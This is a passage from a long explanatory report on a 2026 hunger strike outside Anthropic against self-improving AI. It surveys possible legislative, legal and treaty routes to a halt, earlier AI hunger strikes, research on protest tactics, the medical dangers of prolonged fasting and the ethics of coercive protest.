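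A cap would slow RSI without stopping it unless the office set the limit at zero. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reported that the legislation introduced that day would include a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, which is closer to what Callender wants. California cannot control research in other states, but a moratorium could still have a large effect because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have their headquarters there. According to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, the Legislature does not begin work in earnest until 4 January.

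A California court could also order a halt. On 12 November non-profits including Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) that the suit relies on state laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own warnings about the danger to humanity. A judge would not have to wait for legislators, but would probably hesitate to stop a whole industry under a law about business practices.

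### The federal government

President Trump could act faster than Congress, but his authority to halt domestic AI research is uncertain. President Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry for national defence, that made AI developers report their largest training runs. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Forbidding research would also go much further than requiring companies to report it. The Supreme Court ruled against President Truman when he seized the country's steel mills in 1952 without authority from Congress, and AI companies could cite that case if a president tried to close their research departments.

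The White House has a good deal of influence even without a new law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the Super Intelligence Force, an AI task force that Trump announced in October, had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. They also wrote that a proposed law requiring approval before the release of advanced models would in effect formalise what the administration already does. But neither audits nor delayed releases would stop a company using AI in its own research. Advocacy groups including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) warned Senate leaders in a September letter that voluntary commitments go only as far as the companies allow (ARI, 2026).

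Trump's statements on AI have varied. In September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, as Reuters reported. On 19 November, the day of the protest outside Anthropic, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. He now seems willing to accept some precautions. But he is very unlikely to sign an executive order halting RSI only in America, because it would leave the United States far behind China, the outcome he most wants to avoid.

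Congress has three serious proposals before it. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | Who would test models | What it would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | Independent organisations | A regulator, but no binding federal safety standards |
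| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | A requirement for approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Limits on the growth of capabilities, and required human oversight |

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that the revised FRONTIER Act names RSI as a new category of catastrophic risk. The SAFE AI Act would go much further by letting federal officials limit how fast a company's models improve or what goes into building them, and require "meaningful human oversight" of development. Hashim and colleagues concluded that officials could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

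The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to order a halt almost as soon as it became law, but most of the Act would take 18 months to come into force. If Trump signed it on 1 February 2027, most of its rules would start in August 2028. By then Benjamin Todd's forecast date for nearly complete automation of Anthropic's research would have passed, and Jack Clark's would be a few months away. The emergency powers therefore matter more to Callender, because a secretary who used them against RSI would be using executive power, as his condition requires.

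The proposals face poor odds for now. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills got through House committees over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September. *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that senators had also put forward bills to create a kill switch and to ban superintelligence, with no timetable for a vote. Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January, so sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress, which should help, but Trump could veto a bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses. The SAFE AI Act has only one Republican backer so far, Maloy.

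Anthropic's support could help a bill, though its record is mixed. In October it circulated a draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Amodei's November proposals go much further. Lawmakers will learn which position the company holds when its lobbyists have to take a side on the SAFE AI Act's limits.

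### A treaty with China

The United States and China have the leading AI companies, so they are the most likely parties to the treaty Callender wants Anthropic to lobby for. TechSpot, paraphrasing Callender, calls this treaty "bilateral", but Davis quotes him as saying only "lobbying for a treaty". Under a separate condition, the strike would end if countries ratified a treaty. TechSpot does not describe that treaty as bilateral, so a wider agreement might also satisfy him.

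The president's negotiators must agree on the text of a treaty before the United States can ratify it. Two-thirds of the senators present must then approve it, which means 67 votes if all 100 take part, and the president completes the ratification. Presidents can make some international agreements without a Senate vote, but Callender's condition requires ratification. In China, the Standing Committee of the national legislature, the National People's Congress, decides whether to ratify important treaties.

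Anthropic has suggested arms-control agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. The United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating over those missiles in 1981 and signed a treaty in December 1987. The U.S. Senate approved it less than six months later. Inspectors from each country could visit the other's bases and watch the missiles being destroyed.

Inspectors might be able to check a halt on large training runs in a similar way. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, running for weeks or months in data centres that use a lot of electricity. Inspectors could count the chips, monitor the power supply and examine records of the work the chips had done. But a company can use the same chips to train a model or to answer customers' questions. The superpowers could destroy their missiles because missiles have few peaceful uses, but neither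 country would want to destroy its data centres.

Callender's treaty would also halt AI research, which is much harder to check. Each of the research tasks that Jaffe and Sherburn gave to AI models ran on a single chip. No inspector could find every experiment of that size, and some research needs only a person with an idea. A treaty limited to large training runs would not meet Callender's condition, but it would be easier to enforce and would still slow RSI, because researchers eventually have to try their ideas in a large model.

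Fist and colleagues recommended that the US government use its existing AI dialogue with China to write shared guidelines on rapid gains in capability and to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. IFP, the think tank that published their report, also wants countries with national AI institutes to work on the technology for verification. Governments could do this without first agreeing to a halt. The work still needed doing in August, which suggests that a treaty signed today would be very hard to enforce.

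Neither the American nor the Chinese government is known to have proposed a halt. China's premier, Li Qiang, called in July 2025 for a global organisation for cooperation on AI, but he wanted countries to develop the technology together under common rules. In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, partly to prevent misuse, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Trump's worry about falling behind China is an argument for a treaty, since a halt that bound both countries would not put America behind. Both he and the Chinese government would have to trust the inspections, though.

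### What could happen while Callender is fasting

Callender's larger conditions would take much longer to meet than anyone can safely go without food. The California Legislature starts its main work, and Becerra becomes governor, on 4 January, which would be day 43 of the fast. Lawmakers would then have to debate, amend and pass the bill before officials could set a cap. A federal law would probably take longer, and a treaty would take years.

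Newsom or Trump could in theory issue an emergency order this month, but neither has suggested that he will. Anthropic could put up the warning within days. If it doesn't, the strike will most likely end when Callender reaches the health limits he has set or decides that he has a better use for his time. The California bill might give him one, since its supporters will need people to testify for it and persuade legislators in January.

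## Whether hunger strikes against AI companies work

Hunger strikes against AI companies have brought publicity and some friendly conversations with staff, but no company is known to have given a striker what he asked for. In September 2025 three men fasted outside the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and all three stopped without winning a concession. People who fear advanced AI have argued since then about whether such strikes help, partly because they have different kinds of success in mind. These include getting news coverage, changing minds and changing what a company does, and a strike can achieve one without the next.

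### Why some who share the fear reject the tactic

Mikhail Samin, who shares the strikers' fear of AI, argued against the 2025 strikes in an online exchange with Michaël Trazzi, one of the men fasting. Samin accepted that hunger strikes can be powerful, but only if the public sees the demand as fair, refusal makes the target look cruel, and the striker has a plan and allies. He thought the 2025 strikes did not meet these conditions, because no AI company would change course for a handful of outsiders.

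Other critics argued that a company can wait out a striker who does not intend to die. Callender's promise to stop at set health limits may protect him, but it also lets Anthropic infer that it will probably outlast him. Nearly all the force of such a strike therefore comes from publicity, which can still embarrass a company for several weeks.

That publicity may not reach the right people. Samin, a critic, predicted in 2025 that almost all the attention would come from effective altruists and rationalists, two overlapping communities that have worried about AI for years. Samin also thought the public would learn from a hunger strike that somebody was very frightened of AI, when they needed to hear that many scientists were worried and why.

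Hunger strikes can also damage the movement's reputation. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) describes how AI safety advocates have traditionally worked with laboratories, research centres and think tanks to influence policy, and were cautious about street campaigning because they wanted to be taken seriously. A researcher who hopes to advise a senator might reasonably worry that the senator will associate her with hunger strikers.

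Anthropic's leaders may already be wary of protesters. In a New York Times article quoted in *The pro-Anthropic protest* (Tadepalli 2026), Jasmine Sun wrote that some employees had begun asking whether Anthropic should stop training better models even if its competitors would not. According to Sun, Amodei rejected the idea and urged staff to stop listening to outside activists. A hunger striker outside the office makes it easier for managers to attribute such doubts to activists, even when employees reached them on their own.

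Some commentators would mock the movement whatever tactics it chose. *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement* (Rothman, 2026), an article in the conservative magazine National Review, compares AI campaigners with the Americans who wanted to freeze nuclear arsenals in the 1980s. Its summary quotes the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who called the freeze "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity". Krauthammer had contempt for the demand itself, so a more respectable form of protest would not have changed his mind. The objection that hunger strikes hurt the movement's reputation is stronger for undecided lawmakers, who may know little about AI and judge the cause by the people they see promoting it.

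Campaigners could also achieve more by putting their time and money into work with popular YouTube creators. ControlAI, an AI risk campaign group, got just over 8,000 views across all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A single paid collaboration with a YouTube creator got 1.6 million, and an episode it sponsored of the science show SciShow got 1.8 million. A popular presenter can also explain the argument for several minutes, while a news story about a hunger strike mostly describes the striker. But sponsorship takes money, which Callender may not have, and someone with no budget or following can still go on hunger strike.

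### Why others defend it

The defenders' most modest reply is that nobody has good enough evidence to dismiss hunger strikes. One participant in the 2025 discussions had reviewed research on large non-violent protests and was about 90% confident that they worked. He thought hunger strikes were too different for that evidence to apply, and he was very uncertain about them. But he had seen many people in the movement declare ordinary protest useless despite the evidence, so he distrusted their instincts about hunger strikes too. This is a fair reason to keep an open mind about hunger strikes, but not a reason to go on one.

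Trazzi and his supporters also argued that an extreme act could make a neglected danger a normal subject of public debate. A hunger strike is unusually good at showing sincerity. The sociologist Michael Biggs calls protests of this kind "communicative suffering", because the protester's suffering conveys how much the cause matters to him. Sincerity matters in the debate over AI because many people suspect that companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful. Callender has nothing obvious to sell, and going without food for more than a week is hard to do for show.

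A passer-by who learns that Callender really believes AI might kill everyone has learned very little about AI, because sincere people can be wrong. She would learn more about AI from the statement by Evan Hubinger, who works on the technology and has access to unreleased models. The strike helps only if it leads her to something like that statement. The product warning Callender wants would do this more directly.

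The strongest reply to the critics is that quiet persuasion has already been tried and hasn't worked. The Inquirer reported that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade urging elite institutions to take extinction risk seriously. The money helped people find jobs in AI laboratories, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Over the same decade, the companies advanced rapidly, and some of the people hired to make AI safer ended up working for the companies building it.

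Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, argues that the time left to slow AI is probably short and that grassroots groups have received far too little money compared with the rest of the field. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, criticises colleagues who treat the public as a wild god that is dangerous to wake. She thinks that involving the public carries little danger and that regulating AI too much would do far less harm than regulating it too little. Both arguments support reaching many more people, but neither requires a hunger strike, so a striker has to show that his method reaches them.

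The insiders have also achieved more than this reply suggests. Outside evaluators have worked inside Anthropic, employees across the industry have asked for ways to slow down, and Congress has serious bills before it. People who spent years in laboratories and policy offices probably did more to bring these about than any of the protesters. Neither these developments nor any protest has stopped the race.

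The split is partly about temperament. Pho described a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates say the danger is and how willing they are to take drastic measures. Some activists see this gap as hypocrisy, because writing policy papers can seem absurdly mild to someone who thinks there is a one in ten chance that everyone will die within a decade. But the size of a danger doesn't determine which response will reduce it.

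### Friendliness towards Anthropic

Tadepalli complained that the IPO-day protest had been too gentle. Protesters carried one sign reproaching Anthropic over its past promise not to push the frontier and another that read, "What did METR see?" A speaker ended with "shut it down!", then took the microphone back to explain that this meant recursive self-improvement. Tadepalli thought jokes and appeals like these treated the company as an ally that needed scolding, and that a reporter would see a dispute between allies and conclude that nothing urgent was happening.

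Many of the protesters like the people they were protesting against. Tadepalli quotes one who told the writer Michel Justen that the moral character of Anthropic's staff was often "really good". Tadepalli helped organise the University of California's graduate student strike in 2022, when students worried about upsetting professors they liked. The organisers told them the dispute was with the university, and the professors he talked to understood. He expects safety-minded employees at Anthropic to be just as understanding about a blunter campaign.

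The same criticism applies to part of Callender's protest. His sign telling Anthropic to stop doing a "really stupid idea" is funny to people who know that RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, but nearly meaningless to anyone else walking down Howard Street. Strangers can easily understand a fast, but the strike also depends on them understanding "RSI," which is harder.

Trazzi had a different reason for preferring Anthropic as a target. Shortly before starting his own fast, he explained it in a comment on *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned*, an online copy of Guido Reichstadter's 2025 statement. He thought OpenAI was the more obvious target for a protest against recklessness, but that a man fasting at Anthropic's entrance would start more arguments inside the building because many employees there cared about safety. Amodei had also spoken publicly about the dangers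 of AI, so he would look inconsistent if he treated the striker badly. Trazzi thought Reichstadter was much more likely to get a meeting with Anthropic's leaders than with OpenAI's, and he expected strikes to follow at other companies.

The last prediction came true within hours, because Trazzi made it true himself. There is no report that the meeting ever happened.

### The strikes of September 2025

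Reichstadter stopped eating on 1 September 2025. According to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London*, he wanted Anthropic to stop endangering lives by developing AI and to use its resources to halt the global race through international negotiations. He also wanted Amodei to explain what gave him the right to risk other people's lives. On the first day he gave the lobby's security guard a letter asking Amodei for a meeting, and he said he would keep fasting until Amodei agreed. About two weeks later, Anthropic had not responded publicly.

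He had also fasted for 14 days in April 2022 to press the mayor of Miami-Dade County to declare a climate emergency.

Trazzi, a 29-year-old former AI safety researcher, began his strike outside Google DeepMind in London on 5 September. Denys Sheremet, who had left a master's degree in AI before finishing his thesis, travelled from Amsterdam and joined him on the third day. Waite (2025) reported in *Meet the protesters staging a hunger strike to prevent AI ‘catastrophe’* that Trazzi's one concrete demand was for Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, to say publicly that it would stop developing frontier models if all the other major companies in the West and China did the same.

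| Striker | Target | Length | How the strike ended | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guido Reichstadter | Anthropic, San Francisco | 30 days | He stopped without a known meeting or concession | No public response in the first two weeks |
| Michaël Trazzi | Google DeepMind, London | About a week | He fainted, and two doctors advised him to stop | A colleague passed his letter to Hassabis, but no commitment is known |
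| Denys Sheremet | Google DeepMind, London | 16 days | He stopped within the period he had planned | No commitment is known |

Sheremet had announced a fast of one to three weeks unless Google acted sooner, so stopping did not mean he had given up early. Reichstadter had made a harder promise, to continue until he got a meeting. By that standard his strike failed, although it lasted nearly twice as long as Sheremet's.

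Trazzi chose his demand because he thought Hassabis might agree to it within a couple of weeks. Samin thought the commitment would achieve little, since the other companies would never all stop unless the US government told them to. He would have asked Hassabis to call for government action instead. Another participant answered that this made the demand clever, because DeepMind could accept it while giving up almost nothing, and its acceptance would be a publicity victory for everyone who wanted a pause.

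Trazzi's demand looks more realistic now than it did then. Anthropic has since said it would support a pause on similar terms, and Axios reported that in September 2026 Hassabis backed Amodei's call for a slower pace. But neither company is known to have mentioned the hunger strikes, and much else happened in between, including a large increase in what AI can do and the attack on Hugging Face.

The strikes were more successful at attracting attention. During the London strike, Samin said he would partly change his mind if an interview went viral in the United States with a good message. Trazzi later wrote in *The hunger strike to stop the AI race* that The Verge, The Telegraph and Sky News had featured the protest, and he released a 22-minute documentary as his answer to Samin. The Verge is an American publication, so the strike reached American readers, but Trazzi's list does not settle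 their disagreement because an article can appear in a well-known outlet without going viral.

Reichstadter's fast also helped make Stop AI known locally. KALW (2025), a Bay Area radio station, listed it among the actions bringing the group notoriety, alongside its monthly protests and a subpoena served on Sam Altman on stage. The fast lasted 30 days and required far more effort than the subpoena, which took a few minutes, for the same mention.

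There is less evidence that the strikes persuaded anyone. Trazzi wrote that DeepMind employees had supported the protest internally. Waite saw one part-time researcher come out to ask about it, while many others walked past looking at the floor. Samin doubted that the protest had changed the supportive employees' minds, because some people at DeepMind were already extremely worried about AI. Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, who joined Reichstadter outside Anthropic in 2025 and helped block the entrance in 2026, is a similar case. She was a longtime activist and had become concerned about AI after meeting him at another protest before his fast.

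A student named Adil, who had not come looking for the strike, may be a better example. He passed Google's offices every day, told Waite that he had never seen anyone protest there, and found the strike "really shocking and interesting". He had organised protests on other issues, so he was easier to interest than most people.

Reichstadter fasted again in September 2026, this time at San Francisco City Hall. It is unclear how that strike ended. The location fits a wider change at Stop AI. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* described the group as shifting its focus from AI companies to City Hall. About 20 people attended the press conference where the group announced that Wynd Kaufmyn, one of its organisers, had received two weeks in jail for blockading OpenAI's headquarters.

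### The march of March 2026

On the afternoon of Saturday 21 March 2026, nearly 200 people marched to three AI companies in San Francisco, including Anthropic and OpenAI. At Anthropic they asked Amodei to commit publicly to pausing development. Trazzi had fasted for a week to seek a similar commitment from Hassabis.

The march also won no known commitment at the time. It did produce pictures of a crowd, which are useful to a movement that opponents like to portray as a few eccentrics. Rothman's article in December 2026, more than eight months later, carried a Reuters photograph of the protesters outside OpenAI. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a less accurate picture, an AI-generated illustration of the protest that showed a pink-haired woman screaming in front of a "SAVE OUR JOBS" banner, although the protesters had not come to promote that cause.

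Another advantage of a march is that it can grow, because people can come for a few hours and bring more friends next time. By October 2026 a nationwide protest was calling for a freeze on rapid AI development, and KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) covered its rally at OpenAI's headquarters. Very few of the people who came would have considered going without food for a month.

Waging Nonviolence (2025) offers a more hopeful precedent for a lone protester in Greta Thunberg, who as a teenager with a placard started a movement of schoolchildren and students around the world. Her example is instructive because any pupil could copy it by missing school on a Friday. A hunger strike is hard to copy, which its supporters should welcome. Callender's Thanksgiving table of empty plates came closer to something that thousands of people could do.

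The same article credits the environmental group Extinction Rebellion's "Summer of Uprising" in 2019 with getting the British Parliament to adopt the language of a climate emergency. But the House of Commons declared an emergency on 1 May, before the summer protests. Extinction Rebellion's earlier protests may well have helped, since it had blocked parts of central London in April and police had made more than 1,000 arrests. It also had thousands of participants, and a declaration required very little of Parliament.

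AI protesters may struggle to assemble a crowd like that. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* notes that climate activists disagree about many things but share the aim of limiting global warming. Critics of AI, who include Hollywood writers, residents who object to a data centre and researchers worried about extinction, have no comparable shared aim. "Ban RSI" is a clearer demand than most, but a ban would do little for a screenwriter who fears for her job.

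### Prisoners, governments and companies

The best-known hunger strikes were by prisoners, who had an advantage over Callender because a state is responsible for keeping the people it locks up alive. If a prisoner refuses to eat, the government has to grant the demand, force-feed them, release them or let them die in its custody. Each option is bad for the government. The British government force-fed suffragettes, and when this caused outrage, it passed a law in 1913 that let it release weakened strikers and rearrest them once they recovered.

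Prisoners also have few other ways to protest, which makes outsiders more willing to accept an extreme one. They often demand something the authorities fully control, such as better conditions. In 1981 ten republican prisoners in Northern Ireland died on hunger strike for the right to be treated differently from ordinary criminals. The strike drew worldwide attention, but Margaret Thatcher's government refused to give way while it lasted. Days after it ended, the government allowed prisoners to wear their own clothes, which was one of the strikers' demands, but it never formally recognised republican prisoners as political prisoners.

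Anthropic has no such responsibility for Callender. He can leave Howard Street whenever he likes and has other ways to campaign, so many people would hold him responsible for the outcome. The company cannot force-feed or release him. It can do nothing, as it appears to have done with Reichstadter in 2025, and wait for journalists to lose interest.

A company is vulnerable in some ways that a prison isn't, because its customers can leave and its employees can resign or complain to their managers. Anthropic's staff walk past the striker on their way to work, many share his fear, and the company competes hard to hire people like them. Anthropic therefore has particular reason to care what a few thousand AI researchers think, whereas an elected government may care about public opinion in general. If a strike ever influences the company, it will probably do so through these researchers.

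People who were not in prison have sometimes won concessions by fasting. In 1952 Potti Sriramulu fasted to death to demand a separate Indian state for Telugu speakers. Riots followed, and within days Prime Minister Nehru announced that the government would create one. In June 2026 two hunger strikers from Prosfygika, an occupied housing complex in Athens, ended their strike after the city council passed a resolution, according to *Prosfygika hunger strike ends after Athens council resolution* (Simits, 2026). Sriramulu had the support of millions of Telugu speakers, and the Athens strikers had the support of an organised community.

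The 2021 hunger strike by New York taxi drivers may be the closest parallel to one against a company. Many of the drivers owed hundreds of thousands of dollars for medallions, the permits that let them operate a yellow cab. After drivers had fasted outside City Hall for 15 days, their union reached a deal with the city and the largest lender to reduce the debts. The strike met nearly all of Samin's conditions. The demand was specific and affordable, several politicians supported it, the city had already accepted that the drivers needed help, and the union could negotiate and then tell its members to end the fast.

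Callender's demand for a product warning is also specific, and Anthropic could meet it without giving up much. But he has no union, no known negotiator and no politician fasting beside him. The warning is easy to miss among his eight conditions, and someone who first hears about the demand for a research halt may never learn that a one-page warning would be enough to end the strike.

### What research can predict

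*Starving for Change* (Scanlan, Stoll and Lumm, 2008) studied hunger strikes around the world between 1906 and 2004. Such research can show who uses the tactic and what they want, but it is a poor guide to Callender's chances of success. Historians and journalists are more likely to record a strike that was long, deadly or successful than one that a student abandoned after four days. If failed strikes are recorded less often, the success rate will look too high. Success is also hard to define, since a government may grant one demand out of five or do something it had already planned. And a success rate drawn largely from disputes with governments would be weak evidence about strikes against an AI company.

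Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can randomly assign participants to read about different protests. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments on extreme protest, which it defines as actions that people see as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both. Participants read about movements that had, for instance, blocked a motorway or vandalised property. In all six experiments, they supported a movement less when its tactics were more extreme, and in five they also became less favourable to its cause. They tended to see the extreme tactics as immoral and then to feel they had little in common with the protesters.

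This result counts more against the sit-in at Anthropic's doors than against Callender. Refusing food harms nobody else and blocks no traffic, so observers have less reason to think him immoral. They may still feel that they have little in common with him. His protest could seem less irritating than a roadblock but more alien, because hardly anyone has thought of starving themselves over a technology.

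Extreme tactics can help a cause indirectly. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments on 2,772 people. Participants supported a moderate group more when another group in the same movement used radical tactics, apparently because the moderates seemed reasonable by comparison. A radical agenda alone did not have this effect. Callender's strike might therefore help the organisers of lawful rallies or the sponsors of California's bill, even if nobody came to like Callender.

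Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern outside the laboratory, in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations*. They surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil, a climate activist group, disrupted the M25 motorway around London for several days in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. The rise was larger among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. The researchers had no comparison group that never heard about the protests, so they could not rule out other causes.

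An increase of 2.6 percentage points would be valuable to a campaign, but nearly everyone in Britain had heard of Just Stop Oil by then. If 1% of California's roughly 30 million adults have heard of Callender's strike, and it has the same effect on them, about 8,000 more people would support a moderate group such as the organisers of a lawful rally. That might be worthwhile if they all phoned their state senators, but the change would be too small to show up in a poll. If the effect depends on disruption, the strike would not increase support at all, because Callender is not disrupting anything.

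Researchers could test directly, for very little money, whether hunger strikes against AI companies persuade people. They could show one random group a news report about Callender, another a report about the March 2026 march and a third an article on an unrelated subject, then ask everyone whether they support a limit on RSI. A fourth group could read Hubinger's statement, to show whether the striker made the argument more persuasive. The experiment would not show whether strikes win concessions, which depend on a few executives and officials.

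### Callender's strike so far

Callender has attracted a lot of publicity for someone acting almost alone. Several news outlets covered him within ten days, though much of the early coverage repeated his own posts. Readers who saw only the headlines and summaries of the articles by Ferreira and Davis would have learned that someone was fasting over self-improving AI, but not that Anthropic itself had warned of the danger.

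The only evidence that the strike persuaded anyone is the striker's own report of sympathetic employees and passers-by, who may have agreed with him before he arrived. He has won no known concession, since nothing links Anthropic's training delay to the strike.

Callender could improve his chances by focusing on his demand for the warning, which Anthropic would find more embarrassing to refuse than a halt. He could also ask sympathetic employees to press Amodei for it, since they can raise it every week without fasting.

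## The danger to the striker and the ethics of the tactic

A fast of 40 days could kill Elliot Callender or leave him with permanent brain damage, and starting to eat again would also be dangerous. He says he will stop if his health worsens past limits he has set, so he does not appear to want to die. The ethical dispute is over whether he is appealing to Anthropic's conscience or threatening the company with a death for which the public would hold it responsible.

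### What prolonged fasting does to the body

Without food, the body uses up most of its stored sugar in about a day and then burns mainly fat. It also breaks down muscle, including heart muscle. Strikers become weak, cold and dizzy, and as the weeks pass they risk infections, an irregular heartbeat and organ failure.

Fasting also affects the mind. *Providing health care in politically charged contexts*, a study of medical care during a public hunger strike by asylum seekers in Germany, lists amnesia, delusions and psychotic episodes among the possible effects, and notes that these can severely impair a striker's ability to make decisions. During the Second World War, the physiologist Ancel Keys kept 36 volunteers on a restricted diet for months. Although they were still eating, most went through periods of severe distress, depression and poor concentration, according to *Management of Refeeding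 Syndrome in Medical Inpatients*.

The best-known deaths came in 1981, when ten republican prisoners in Northern Ireland died after fasts lasting 46 to 73 days. The damage began well before they died. Pat McGeown, who survived, was in a coma by his 42nd day, when his family authorised doctors to treat him. He died of a heart attack in 1996, aged 40, though nobody can be sure the fast caused it.

Callender's 40th day would be New Year's Day. A fast of "40+ days" would take him to the stage at which one of the 1981 strikers lost consciousness. Another died a few days further into his fast. Those men had prison doctors nearby, while Callender has been spending his days on a pavement. He would not be safe even if he stopped earlier, because people begin a fast with different reserves and some have undiagnosed illnesses.

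People who survive long fasts can make fasting look safer than it is. The performer David Blaine survived 44 days on water in London, but *Traditional and Medical Applications of Fasting* reports that doctors then found vitamin deficiencies and abnormal liver function. In 1920 the Lord Mayor of Cork, Terence MacSwiney, lasted so long on hunger strike in a London prison that some people suspected his supporters of secretly feeding him. Macfie (1920) replied in *Death from Starvation* that such a long fast was not very surprising, but MacSwiney had died five days before the article appeared.

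### Why the harm can be permanent

Some of the worst lasting damage comes from a lack of thiamine, or vitamin B1, which the brain needs to turn sugar into energy. A severe shortage causes Wernicke's encephalopathy, an emergency whose classic signs are confusion, trouble moving the eyes and an unsteady walk. If doctors miss it or treat it too late, the patient may develop Korsakoff syndrome, which is chronic memory loss. *A Clinician's View of Wernicke-Korsakoff Syndrome* lists hunger strikes among the less well-known causes.

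*Thirty Days without a Bite* describes a 36-year-old man who came to hospital confused and struggling to see after thirty days without food. He had Wernicke's encephalopathy. He also had paranoid schizophrenia and was not on hunger strike, and a single case cannot show how common Wernicke's is among strikers. A striker might not notice it in time because, according to the report, only a third of patients show all three classic signs. About 85% are left with lasting changes in thinking or behaviour, though this figure may be too high for a healthy young man because many patients have drunk heavily for years.

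Bad treatment can cause the same injury. Medact, a British health campaign group, attributes some cases among Turkish hunger strikers to doctors who force-fed them without knowing how to care for starving patients.

### Why eating again is dangerous

When a starved person eats, the body's cells suddenly draw phosphate, potassium and other minerals out of the blood. If the blood runs short of them, the heart, lungs and nerves can fail. Doctors call this refeeding syndrome. *Personalized Nutrition in the Pediatric ICU*, a review about critically ill children, links it to a high risk of death.

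Allied doctors learned the danger of rapid refeeding at the end of the Second World War, when starving people they had rescued fell ill and died after being fed, as *One Page in the History of Starvation and Refeeding* recounts. In one set of observations, one in five starving detainees died within days of returning to a normal diet. *Traditional and Medical Applications of Fasting* repeats an estimate that refeeding killed as many as 14,000 people at Belsen. That number is probably too high, since typhus was killing many of the camp's survivors at the same time.

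Doctors still often overlook refeeding syndrome because its symptoms resemble those of other illnesses. Fayeulle and colleagues found in 2010 that about nine in ten hunger strikers in French prisons, where doctors were on hand, had received no help with eating again. Callender will need medical supervision when he ends his fast, even if he feels well.

### What Callender has said about his own risk

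By the tenth day, Callender was talking with Pho about his risk of dying, so he has at least considered it. His promise to stop at set health limits is the clearest evidence that he wants to survive.

A serious weakness of the promise is that Callender has to apply the limits himself, and fasting can damage the judgement he needs to do so. He might also find it hard to stop while supporters and reporters are counting the days. No set of measurements detects every danger, since a person can have a dangerous heart rhythm or early brain injury before any of his measurements look alarming. The limits would protect him better if a doctor had reviewed them and someone he trusts had agreed to make him keep to them.

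### Persuasion or coercion

In an interview published by Faculti (2022), the political theorist Guy Aitchison discusses three roles of a hunger strike: communicative, coercive and expressive. By fasting, Callender communicates how serious he thinks the danger is, puts pressure on Anthropic, and expresses a refusal to carry on as normal, which may matter to him whether or not anyone gives way.

Callender is fasting at Anthropic's entrance to pressure the company to act, and two common defences of hunger strikes leave out that kind of pressure. Medical ethicists treat the striker as a patient refusing treatment, which any competent adult may do. Some American legal scholars treat the fast as symbolic speech, which the Constitution protects. Both defences fit part of what Callender is doing, but he could refuse food at home or make his argument while eating, so neither explains why he is fasting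 there.

Some political philosophers therefore accept that hunger strikes are coercive and argue that they can still be right. Workers coerce an employer when they stop work, and few people think every strike is wrong. But these philosophers are mainly defending prisoners, whose only official complaints procedure may be run by the people mistreating them. Callender can publish, lobby, vote and sue. He could reply that Anthropic never asked his permission to put him at risk, and that lawful remedies are too slow if RSI is close. That reply depends on his timetable being right, because lawmakers would have time to act if RSI were a few years away.

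Gandhi, who fasted many times, objected to most hunger strikes. According to the criminal justice magazine Inquest, he regarded his own fasts as pleas to fellow Indians and condemned those of the suffragettes and Irish republicans as coercive, violent and close to blackmail. He thought a fast should move people who already care about the person fasting to live up to their own principles, not force an opponent to give way.

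Gandhi found the distinction hard to keep. In 1918 he fasted during a strike at the textile mills of Ahmedabad to hold the workers to their pledge not to give in. The mill owners, who were his friends, soon agreed to arbitration, and he admitted in his autobiography that the fast had put improper pressure on them. In 1932 he fasted against a plan for separate electorates for Dalits, then known as untouchables. The Dalit leader B. R. Ambedkar gave way and later denounced the fast as coercion. A fast can evidently coerce even when the person fasting means only to persuade.

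Callender is doing some of each. Many of Anthropic's staff share his fear, and a fast that makes them ask whether they are acting on it resembles Gandhi's appeals to his own side. But in the remark Ferreira quoted, Callender also counted on bad press to pressure the company, and Gandhi would have objected to that.

### The warning label and the full halt

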